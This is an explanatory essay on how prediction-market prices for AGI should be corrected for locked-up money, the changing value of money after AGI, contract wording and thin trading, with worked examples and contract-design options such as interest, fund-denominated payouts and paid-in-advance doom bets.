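The calculation can easily mislead when the forecast and the contract cover different events. Since the autumn of 2023, Metaculus forecasters have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%. In June 2026, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2031 cost 73 cents. The Metaculus question allows nine more years and doesn't require an announcement. Putting 95% and 73 cents into the formula gives an R of 0.14. With γ at 4, this would mean traders expect AGI to raise their consumption by 63%, which sounds reasonable. But if the same forecasters would have given 73% to an announcement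 before 2031, R would be 1 and there would be no risk premium.

The general AI question that Andrews and Farboodi used to sort the releases matches Kalshi's contract no better. It requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, show general skill with robots and do well on a set of knowledge tests, and a company could announce AGI without meeting any of these requirements.

Explosive growth has a better match. Metaculus forecasters predict when the world economy will first exceed its previous yearly peak by 30%, and the same event can win Barnett his bet with Caplan. However, only 144 people had answered that question by June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for the one on general AI. The bet's odds come from just two people, and because they tied their stakes to the stock market, comparing those odds with the forecast would measure a mixture of R and expected stock returns.

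The estimate of R also depends on who is surveyed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed economists, AI experts and superforecasters in 2026. In an invented example, three such groups put the chance of an event at 10%, 20% and 40% while the contract costs 15 cents. The implied values of R are 1.6, 0.71 and 0.26. The first would mean that traders fear the event, and the other two that they expect to gain from it. To choose among these values, a reader has to know which group thinks most like the traders who set the price, so it would be better to survey those traders directly.

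Few groups have a good record of forecasting AI, which makes it hard to choose one to rely on. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and only company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd's own forecast, bolder than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 94% by September.

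The effect of a survey error on the method depends on whether traders make the same error. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%, but a survey gives 10% and the contract costs 15 cents. If traders also believe 10%, their R is 1.6 and the survey gives the correct risk premium, but the corrected price is 10%, half the true probability. If traders believe 20%, their R is 0.71, and a reader who trusts the survey will lower a price that was already too low.

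## Can contracts be designed to need less correction?

Correcting a price requires guessing discount rates, traders' habits and R. An exchange could reduce this guesswork by changing what traders stake, what a winning share pays or when the money changes hands. Most of these changes fix only one distortion, and some add a new one.

### Interest and early refunds

Interest on open positions reduces the settlement discount, and removes it for a trader who wants only a bank's rate of return. Interest doesn't change R, because earning 4% during the wait doesn't affect what a dollar is worth after AGI. Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for settled contracts to show much about waits of several years.

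*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* tested paying interest on positions in 400 simulated markets. Each had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, who received private evidence about an event with a true chance of 5% or 95%. They could also put money into a safe asset or a stock fund. When the event was two years away and positions earned no interest, traders held 17% of their wealth in the market. With interest of 4% a year, they held 62%, close to the 75% in markets that settled after four days. Interest also recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait.

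That loss was small to begin with: 0.72 percentage points, compared with the roughly 6 that theory predicted. Maresca also excluded cautious traders because they hardly traded in the pilot runs. The experiment is better evidence that interest brings money into a market than that it corrects large pricing errors.

How much correction a price needs depends partly on how interest is paid. Exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, so if someone buys $500 worth of shares and the price halves, they earn interest on only $250. Long Bets, a service of the Long Now Foundation, invests equal stakes from two people and gives the winner's charity both stakes but only half the investment income. In an example from *long bets by confidence level*, two stakes of $1,000 at 7% a year give the charity about $2,967 after ten years. Either person could instead have put $1,000 into a charitable fund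 and had $1,967 to give away for certain, so the bet makes sense only for someone at least 66% sure of winning, even though the odds are even.

On a blockchain exchange, traders can stake a token that earns a return. Gebele and Matthes suggest this as a clean way to pay interest on every position instead of a selected few, and mention TrueO's TYD token as an example. Traders would then also bear the risk that the token, or whatever earns its return, fails.

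Conversion rules return traders' money early instead of compensating them for waiting. They work only if exactly one of the listed outcomes can win, so an exchange would have to replace its overlapping AGI deadlines with separate periods, such as 2027, 2028, 2029–2030 and "later or never". Suppose everybody knows that no announcement will come before 2031, and a dollar paid then is worth 82 cents today, so the "later or never" share is worth 82 cents. One share of each must cost $1 in total, so the other three cost 18 cents together, or 6 cents each if traders price them alike. But a single contract on an announcement before 2031 could also have cost 18 cents. Conversion brings the price for each period closer to its true probability of zero, but it doesn't improve their total, because somebody still has to wait for the "later or never" share to pay.

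### Payment in shares of a fund

A contract doesn't have to pay in dollars. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990), an early proposal for betting markets on scientific questions, described contracts of the form "X if A", where X can be any asset. A bank splits X into "X if A" and "X if not A", and gives X back to anyone who returns both. If X is a share in a stock fund, the stakes stay invested in stocks, so people who would have held the fund anyway give up no return by betting. For questions that take decades to settle, Hanson suggested a fund that holds a little of everything in the world.

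Paying in fund shares also changes the correction for the value of money. Let the fund be worth A times as much with AGI as without it, and let φ be the price of "one fund share if AGI arrives", measured in fund shares. A buyer gains 1 − φ shares with probability p and loses φ shares otherwise. With AGI, each share is worth A times as many dollars, and each of those dollars is worth R. The buyer breaks even when

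pRA(1 − φ) = (1 − p)φ,

which in odds is

φ / (1 − φ) = RA × p / (1 − p).

So RA replaces R, as it did in Caplan's stock-linked bet with Barnett. The price equals the probability if RA is 1, which requires the fund to gain exactly as much from AGI as a dollar loses.

One portfolio always meets that condition for an investor with log utility who lives on investments alone. The result comes from Long (1990), in *The numeraire portfolio*. The portfolio is the growth-optimal one, which maximises the average logarithm of final wealth, and a numeraire is a unit for measuring prices. Let the portfolio be worth V₀ today and V₁ when the contract settles. Suppose the investor sells a tiny part of it to buy some other asset, which costs x today and pays X at settlement. Each extra dollar at settlement adds utility of 1/V₁, so the purchase adds X/V₁ on average. Selling x dollars' worth of the portfolio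 gives up a fraction x/V₀ of final wealth, which costs x/V₀ in log utility. If the portfolio was already the best one, the two must be equal:

x / V₀ = E[X / V₁].

The left side is the asset's price in units of the portfolio, and the right side is its average payout in the same units under physical probabilities. For a contract that pays one unit of the portfolio if AGI arrives, X/V₁ is 1 with AGI and 0 without it. Its average is therefore p, so the contract costs exactly p units.

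*Quantization Under the Real-world Measure* (2018) notes that Long's result holds only under certain constraints. One is that the portfolio must keep some value in every outcome, which is impossible if AGI causes human extinction. If AGI has a 15% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of killing everyone when it does, the price would be about 12.4%, which is the probability that AGI arrives given that someone survives to be paid.

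### How close does an index fund come?

An exchange would have to use a real fund, and a stock index isn't the growth-optimal portfolio. According to *Benchmark-Neutral Pricing* (2024), that portfolio borrows heavily to buy stocks. Suppose AGI would double the value of the index and triple the value of the growth-optimal portfolio. For a log-utility investor who holds the growth-optimal portfolio, R is one third and A is 2, so RA is 0.67. If the event has a 15% chance, a contract that pays one index share would cost 10.5% of a share, while a contract that pays a dollar would cost 5.6 cents. Paying in index shares instead of dollars therefore removes about half of the error.

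Private AI capital has a similar effect. An employee of an unlisted AI company might become three times as rich in a world where the index only doubled, and the same figures would apply. Someone with all their wealth in the index would still price the contract correctly. But if private companies took all the gains and the index didn't rise, A would be 1, and paying in index shares would correct nothing.

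The design fails worst for people who live on wages. The table shows what the two traders from earlier examples would pay for an event they both give a 15% chance, with γ at 4:

| Trader's consumption if AGI arrives | Paid in dollars | Paid in a fund that doubles | Paid in a fund that rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 50% | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| Falls 25% | 36% | 53% | 74% |

If displaced traders set the price, paying in stocks makes it less accurate, because a dollar is already worth more to them after AGI and a fund share would also be worth more dollars. In *janpro's shortform*, janpro suggested index-fund contracts as a cure for lock-up. One objection in the discussion was that the event may be correlated with the index and "mess up the probabilities". For a log-utility investor, that correlation corrects the probabilities.

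An exchange could work out A by listing both versions. The odds of the fund price are RA times the odds of the event, and the odds of the dollar price are R times the odds of the event, so dividing the first by the second gives A. If the dollar contract cost 15 cents and the fund contract cost 0.26 of a share, A would be about 2, meaning traders expect AGI to double the fund's value. The exchange would still need to know R to choose between 15% and 26% as the probability.

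Hanson expected such distortions to be minor in general, but made an exception for the claim that technology is about to make everyone so rich that money stops mattering. Hardly anyone who believed this would bet on it.

In *Robots took most jobs insurance*, Hanson applies the split to mass unemployment. The event might be labour force participation dropping from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. Workers would buy index funds that become theirs if this happens, and investors would own the same funds if it doesn't. Hanson proposes reading the price ratios for different deadlines as probabilities. But workers would be buying insurance, which pushes RA above 1. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300. With RA at 3.2, the insurance would cost about $930, and the price ratio would imply a 3% risk.

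### Bets paid in advance

A contract that pays after extinction can't reward anyone for predicting it. In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposed trading tickets to a shelter, perhaps in a mine stocked with years of food. A ticket would keep its value until very close to the disaster, and its price would rise with the danger. But a mine protects people from a pandemic better than from a hostile AI, and one commenter expected whoever was in power to confiscate the tickets.

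A simpler solution is for the doubter to pay first. In early 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans still live on the Earth's surface.

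Let e be the chance that the world ends and r the return above inflation that the $100 could have earned over t years. The two sides of the bet are worth the same when 200(1 − e) = 100(1 + r)ᵗ, which gives

e = 1 − (1 + r)ᵗ / 2.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 in less than four years. The table gives e for both, using 12.9 years for the first and four for the second:

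| Return above inflation | Yudkowsky, 2017 | Colburn, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |

The longer bet depends much more on interest. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate $100 would double by 2030 anyway.

These figures only set limits on what each bettor believes. At 2%, Yudkowsky should put the chance of doom above 35% and Caplan should put it below, but either estimate could be far from 35%. Someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card at 10% above inflation would gain by taking Yudkowsky's side even if they were sure they would have to repay.

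Nobody pays anything after the catastrophe, so R drops out of the formula. The formula instead depends on the return that people could earn if the catastrophe were impossible, the same unobservable number that the bond calculation needed. The design could also work for AGI without extinction. A doubter would pay the believer now, and the believer would repay only if AGI had not arrived by the deadline. That would suit people who expect money not to matter after AGI, although someone would still have to decide whether AGI had arrived.

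The doubter, however, is making an unsecured loan. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't repay in a surviving world, his boundary at 2% interest would drop from 35% to 28%. A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* argues that someone who truly expects the world to end will spend everything first, and that a sensible lender will foresee this. Another replies that the borrower could still work to pay off the debt. Econlib (2012) also identifies trustworthiness as the main obstacle and suggests that lawyers and insurance companies might overcome it.

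Escrow would defeat the purpose, because if Yudkowsky had to deposit $200 to receive $100, he would have $100 less to spend before the world ended. An exchange whose users don't know each other can't rely on promises, so bets of this kind are likely to remain private. They can still be fairly large. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* records one for 10,000 euros.

### Contracts on earlier milestones

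Traders can avoid most of the wait by betting on earlier events. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a 2026 proposal in the newsletter Empiricrafting, suggests contracts on AI benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, and on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. Yearly figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which cover about 830 occupations, could be used to settle the employment contracts.

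R would also be less of a problem for occupation contracts. A bookkeeper might overpay for a contract that pays if bookkeeping jobs disappear, but most investors would be about as rich either way and could take the other side. They would stop being able to play this role only if most occupations shrank together.

The difficulty is getting from the milestone back to AGI. Let M be a milestone, such as a benchmark score by the end of 2027. The chance of AGI by 2030 is

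P(AGI) = P(M) × P(AGI if M) + (1 − P(M)) × P(AGI if not M).

Suppose a good market prices M at 60%, and a reader thinks AGI has a 20% chance if M happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The reader's overall probability of AGI is then 14%. If the 20% could be anything from 10% to 40%, the overall probability could be anything from 8% to 26%, however accurate the price of M is. And if the price of M rises by 10 percentage points, the probability of AGI rises by only 1.5 percentage points.

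Benchmark scores can also stop showing how close AGI is. Scores on FrontierMath rose much faster than even Todd had expected, and people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Bets on an Extreme Future* makes a similar objection to bets on trends such as the price of computing power, which may continue smoothly whether or not AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Employment figures have the opposite weakness, because they can fall in a recession that has nothing to do with AI. Investment in data centres responds to what companies expect of AI, so a contract on it would partly measure those companies' forecasts.

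### Conditional contracts

A conditional contract could price the missing link, the probability of AGI by 2030 if M happens. If M doesn't happen, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the money. Hanson gets the same result by splitting X twice, first into "X if M" and then into "X if M and AGI". Dividing the second price by the first gives the conditional probability, provided a dollar is worth the same with and without AGI once M has happened. Otherwise, the ratio needs the usual correction for R. The contract also locks up traders' money again because it runs until 2030, and traders whose bets are cancelled gain nothing for the wait.

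For forecasting, it doesn't matter whether M causes AGI or merely tends to come before it. It matters a great deal if someone uses conditional prices to choose a policy. Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, and Congress is more likely to restrict AI development if it is fast. The restrictions reduce the chance of AGI in both cases:

| | Chance of restrictions | AGI without restrictions | AGI with restrictions |
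|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress (30% likely) | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Slow progress (70% likely) | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Overall | 18.5% | 19% | 33% |

Perfectly accurate conditional contracts would cost 33 cents with restrictions and 19 cents without them. The price is higher with restrictions because they are more likely when progress is fast, not because they bring AGI closer.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces this objection through several earlier writers. Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to choose policies by such prices. Hanson accepts the problem, which he calls decision selection bias, and answers that the market should control the decision as far as possible, which removes outside influences such as news that only legislators have seen. Congress seems unlikely to let a market decide AI policy, so for the foreseeable future these prices will reflect both the effect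 of a law and the reasons for passing it.

### Paying for better prices

Thin trading is easier to fix with money. Hanson proposed that donors fund an automatic trader that always offers to buy and sell, at prices that depend only on what it already holds. It loses money only to people who move the price towards the final answer. TheZvi, a blogger on prediction markets, similarly argues that traders need someone they can expect to win money from, and that a sponsor can volunteer for that role.

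We can estimate what this might cost using Hanson's later logarithmic scoring rule. Someone who moves the price of YES from π₁ to π₂ receives b × log(π₂/π₁) if the event happens and b × log((1 − π₂)/(1 − π₁)) if it doesn't, where b sets the size of the subsidy. Suppose a researcher finds that a 13-cent contract should cost 8 cents. Correcting the price earns the researcher 0.0126b on average. For that to be $10,000, b must be about $800,000, and the sponsor could lose up to $1.6 million if the event happens.

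Even that might not be enough for a long contract. The researcher would have to stake about $386,000 to earn the $10,000, a return of 2.6%. A larger b raises the stake and the profit in the same proportion, so the return stays at 2.6% whatever the sponsor spends. If the researcher could earn 5% a year elsewhere and the contract has more than about six months to run, correcting the price isn't worth it unless the sponsor also pays interest.

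*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* prefers a different kind of subsidy, in which AI companies, other large technology firms or charities pay traders to keep good offers open. Polymarket already allows this. The proposal sets four tests for a contract that deserves such money:

- Anyone can check the outcome. "AI caused sales to double" fails, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI.
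- The data will keep appearing in the same form. Anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure fails.
- The outcome is too big for a trader to manipulate.
- Enough people care about the question to trade on it.

The contracts on an OpenAI announcement do badly on the second and third tests, since a few executives decide whether to make the announcement. Contracts on GDP growth pass the first three but have attracted little trading. Sponsorship can help with the fourth test, though the proposal leaves open how much a market needs before its prices become informative. One commenter adds that a few sponsors with similar views could produce a busy market and a narrow bid-ask spread without adding new information.

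A forecasting tournament is a cheaper comparison. Another commenter, who works at Metaculus, notes that its tournament on jobs and automation has a $35,000 prize pool and also pays professional forecasters. Entrants don't stake their own money, so their forecasts need no correction for lock-up, and the value of a dollar after AGI affects their incentives only through the prizes.

Sponsoring a market doesn't change how AGI would affect its traders. It may attract some traders whose R is closer to 1, but if the displaced trader's R of 3.2 is typical, a contract on AGI will trade at about 36 cents when the chance of AGI is 15%, whether the open offers total $9,000 or $9 million.

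## What range of probabilities does one quoted price support after the corrections?

Suppose a contract costs 15 cents and pays $1 if AGI arrives within four years. We assume for now that it pays on AGI itself, not on an announcement. We need to correct the price for the bid-ask spread, for money being locked up until the contract settles, and for the value of a dollar after AGI. Nobody knows the exact inputs, so the corrections give a range of probabilities.

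There is a precedent in research on stock market crashes. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) collects every risk-neutral distribution that fits between the bid and ask prices of options, whereas analysts usually fit one smooth curve through the prices. It then converts each distribution to physical probabilities by assuming an investor who holds the market and has a risk aversion (γ) of 2.

### One contract through every step

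Let the bid be 14 cents and the ask 16, and suppose traders want a return of 5% a year. Over four years D is then 0.82 if positions earn nothing and 0.96 if they earn 4%. Buyers of YES pay the ask and sellers receive the bid, so the risk-neutral probability p* lies in the range

1 − (1 − bid)/D ≤ p* ≤ ask/D.

The earlier formula for R, with p* in place of the price, then gives the physical probability. The table uses the two traders from earlier examples, both with a γ of 4. R is 0.2 if AGI would raise the price-setting trader's consumption by half, and 3.2 if AGI would cut that consumption by a quarter.

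| After correcting for | No interest | 4% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Bid and ask | 14–16% | 14–16% |
| Locked-up money | 0–19% | 11–17% |
| Value of a dollar | 0–55% | 4–50% |
| Announcement instead of AGI, with h = 60% and f = 5% | 0–64% | 3–57% |
| The same, with h from 30% to 90% and f from 1% to 10% | 0–90% | 0.3–85% |

If everybody could buy and sell at exactly 15 cents, the third row would be 0–53% without interest and 4–48% with it.

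The last two rows are for a contract that pays when a company announces AGI. Although they come last in the table, the calculation converts the probability of an announcement into a probability of AGI before it applies R, because an unfounded announcement hardly changes what a dollar is worth. It corrects for locked-up money before both steps, because traders have to wait whatever the reason for the payout.

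These ranges are not confidence intervals, because the probability reaches either end only if every input is off in the same direction, and R could also lie outside the two values in the table.

More price data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range much. *Misspecified Recovery* (2014) shows that even a full set of asset prices isn't enough to separate investors' beliefs from how much they value money in each outcome. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) adds that traders can hedge AI risk and prediction market events only partly, so it's unrealistic to assume even a single risk-neutral probability.

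### Which input matters most?

The next table starts from 15% and changes one input at a time, leaving the others at values that need no correction.

| Input | Assumed values | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bid and ask | 14 and 16 cents | 14–16% |
| Locked-up money, 4% interest | 5% required return | 12–16% |
| Locked-up money, no interest | 5% required return | 0–18% |
| Value of a dollar | R from 0.2 to 3.2 | 5–47% |
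| Announcements | h from 30% to 90%, f from 1% to 10% | 6–48% |

For a contract on AGI itself, uncertainty about R widens the range by far the most. If a reader knew that R was 1, the range with 4% interest would shrink from 4–50% to 11–17%. Knowing the exact discount instead would only shrink it to 5–49%. For a contract on an announcement, uncertainty about h and f widens the range about as much as uncertainty about R.

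If the market pays no interest, the lower end of the range is zero whatever R is, because buying NO at 85 cents returns only about 4% a year even if AGI is impossible. The price can rule out a belief close to zero only if the market pays interest or there is evidence that its traders are patient.

The gap between bid and ask can also be wide. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed 18% for a valuation between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion. YES cost 21 cents and NO cost 85 cents, so the bid for YES was 15 cents, six cents below the ask. That outcome had drawn $127,216 in trading, more than the whole contract on an OpenAI announcement had by June 2026.

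There are two ways to narrow R, and neither is very reliable. *Does the Market Anticipate?* (2026) studies how investors price a risk with one good and one bad outcome, and surmises that in normal markets a dollar is worth one to two times as much after the bad outcome as after the good one. Since AGI could be the good outcome or the bad one, R would lie between 0.5 and 2, and a price of 15 cents would imply a probability of 8–26%. But this range assumes normal markets, and few people would call AGI a normal market risk.

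Bond yields are a better check. A trader who puts AGI at 47% and has an R of 0.2 should value a certain dollar in four years 37.5% less than if they thought AGI impossible, and so would want about 12 percentage points more interest a year on a four-year bond. At the other end, a trader who puts AGI at 5% and has an R of 3.2 would accept about 2.7 points less. Real yields of around 3% make it unlikely that many investors think like the first trader. That trader would also want more than the 5% return used in the lock-up step, so the assumptions behind the top of the range are not very consistent. People who bet on AGI may differ from people who buy bonds, but I would need evidence of that before taking 50% as seriously as 10%.

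### Why not apply a calibration slope as well?

Finishing with a slope from the historical record, such as the average of 1.3 that Le found for trades more than a month before closing, would correct twice for locked-up money. Part of that slope measures the effect of locked-up money, which the lock-up step has already removed.

If positions earn no interest, a price of 15 cents fits any belief from 0 to 18%, and a reader might settle on the middle, 9%. Applying a slope of 1.3 to the original 15 cents also gives about 9%. Applying the slope to the corrected 9% gives 5%, but this corrects for much the same distortion twice.

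One solution is to use the long-dated slope and skip the lock-up step, though the past contracts had waits much shorter than four years. Another is to keep the lock-up step and use only the part of the slope that lock-up doesn't explain. Gebele and Matthes found that their discount removed 48% to 88% of the pattern linked to waiting. If the discount removed the same share of the slope's excess over 1, a slope of 1.3 would shrink to between 1.04 and 1.16, and 15% would become 12–14%. This is only a rough guide, because their figure comes from contracts priced at 90 cents or more. The reduced slope should be applied after the lock-up step and before the corrections for announcements and R, because it describes how traders misprice the payout itself.

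Le's slopes also vary with trade size. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.19 for single-contract trades and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. The difference was not robust on Polymarket, so it is unclear which slope would suit an AGI contract whose trades are mostly small.

### What can a jump in the price show?

A change in price can be informative even when the price level is not, because R cancels out of the change in log-odds as long as it stays the same. The change in percentage points still depends on R. When the price rises from 10 cents to 20, the probability rises from 36% to 56% if R is 0.2, and from 3% to 7% if R is 3.2.

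*A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2023) gives a more extreme example. Someone who values a dollar nine times as much if an event happens as if it doesn't (R = 9) will pay 90 cents for a contract on an event they think has a 50% chance. If the price then drops to 10 cents and R is still 9, their belief must have dropped to about 1%. But if R can move freely, their belief might have stayed at 50% while R fell from 9 to one ninth.

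News about AI can easily move R. Suppose a new model raises the chance of AGI from 10% to 15%, and R was 1 before the release. If the release also convinces traders that AGI would leave them 12% richer than they had thought, R drops to 0.63 with a γ of 4, and the price stays at 10 cents. If it instead convinces them that they would lose their jobs to AGI, and R rises to 1.5, the price goes to 21 cents. A reader who assumes a stable R will then overestimate the change in probability. *Beneath the VIX* (2026) makes the general point for options that a constant priced probability need not mean a constant physical probability.

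Some news changes R but barely changes the probability of AGI. For example, when an AI company lists its shares, ordinary savers can buy a stake in gains that would otherwise go to private owners. A new tax on AI profits could have a similar effect. A price jump after either kind of news is therefore poor evidence about when AGI will arrive.

For a contract on an announcement, f can change too. If h is 60% and f is 5%, a price of 10 cents implies a 9% chance of AGI, before any correction for R. If f then rose to 16% and the price rose to 20 cents, the implied chance of AGI would still be 9%.

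The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 could have moved all of these inputs at once, and nobody could separate those effects using one contract's price. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman said that people may look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this model. That suggests OpenAI might use the term more freely, which would raise f. The evidence about the model's abilities was mixed. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, with software built for it, but 62.7% with the test's standard software. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day that Huang declared AGI had arrived.

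Locking up traders' money can also keep the price from responding to news. Suppose news raises everyone's probability estimate from 3% to 8% on a four-year contract that pays no interest. A price of 15 cents is inside the no-trade band both before and after the news, so it needn't move. With 4% interest, the price could be at most 6.6 cents before the news and would have to be at least 7.7 cents after it. Paying interest therefore makes both the level of the price and its changes more informative.

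The size of a price jump is less reliable than its direction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence in experiments, sports betting and financial markets. An AGI price may therefore move too far after a small product update and not far enough after a breakthrough.

Augenblick and Lazarus offer a test for overreaction across many contracts. If people update their beliefs rationally, the squared changes in a belief add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known, where p is the starting belief. For a belief of 15%, that is 0.1275. Six moves between 10% and 25% add up to 0.135, which is already above that average. Prices can move somewhat more than beliefs when R differs from 1, but Augenblick and Lazarus found far too much movement in S&P 500 options for any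 plausible R to explain. The excess movement was associated with signs of overreaction, not with signs of a changing price of risk. One AGI contract can't prove overreaction, since 0.1275 is only an average, but repeated swings without major news are a reason to suspect it.

In a thin market, the price may also jump just because someone withdrew an offer. *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2025) proposes a model that works in log-odds and filters out trading noise before looking for jumps. The model still describes the risk-neutral probability, so a jump that passes the filter could come from a change in R.

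### Comparing two deadlines or two exchanges

R doesn't cancel when comparing contracts with different deadlines, because it is probably closer to 1 for the earlier one. Suppose a two-year contract costs 10 cents and a four-year contract costs 15, with no distortion from locked-up money. Read directly as probabilities, these prices imply a 5% chance of AGI in the third or fourth year. If R is 0.8 for the first contract and 0.5 for the second, the corrected probabilities are 12% and 26%, so the chance of AGI in those two years is 14%.

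If R is instead 1.2 for the earlier deadline and 2 for the later one, the probabilities are 8.5% and 8.1%. The later deadline can't have the lower probability, because AGI within two years is also AGI within four. Prices for a series of deadlines can't determine R, but they can rule out some combinations of values. These two prices rule out any R for the later deadline that is more than about 1.6 times the R for the earlier one.

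The discount also differs between deadlines and changes as a deadline approaches. It barely changes over a day or two, so a sudden jump in the price is easier to interpret than a decline over a year.

Two contracts that pay under the same conditions are easier to compare, since R is the same for anyone who can trade both. Suppose Kalshi and Polymarket were at opposite ends of the 11–15% range that Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported for an OpenAI announcement during 2026. Buying YES on the cheaper exchange and NO on the other would cost 96 cents in total and pay $1 about a year later, a return of roughly 4% before fees. A trader who wants 5% wouldn't make that trade, so the price gap doesn't show that the two groups of traders disagreed about OpenAI.

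The pair also carries a small risk. Only Polymarket accepts press reports as evidence, so the exchanges could rule differently on the same statement. Someone holding YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket could then lose both bets.

### Before quoting a price

On 10 October 2026, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. published *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, which described the probability as too high for investors to ignore. The article relied on a post by Polymarket and gave no bid, ask, trading volume or rule for what would count as a pause. With three weeks left, the correction for locked-up money was small, but the corrections for the contract's wording and the market's depth could have been large.

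A journalist or policy analyst who wants to quote a price on AGI can avoid most mistakes with a few checks:

- Read the rule and name the event that pays, such as "OpenAI announces AGI before 2030".
- Give the bid, the ask and the amount on offer at each, with the date.
- Check how long the money stays locked up and whether this particular contract earns interest.
- Work out the probability for at least one R below 1 and one above it, and publish the range.
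- After a jump, ask whether the news concerned the technology, the company's choice of words or who would profit, and see whether the price moved on another exchange.

For the contract in the first table, with 4% interest, a fair summary would be: "Traders are paying about 15 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives within four years. That price is consistent with a probability from about 4% to 50%, depending mainly on whether traders expect AGI to make them richer or poorer."
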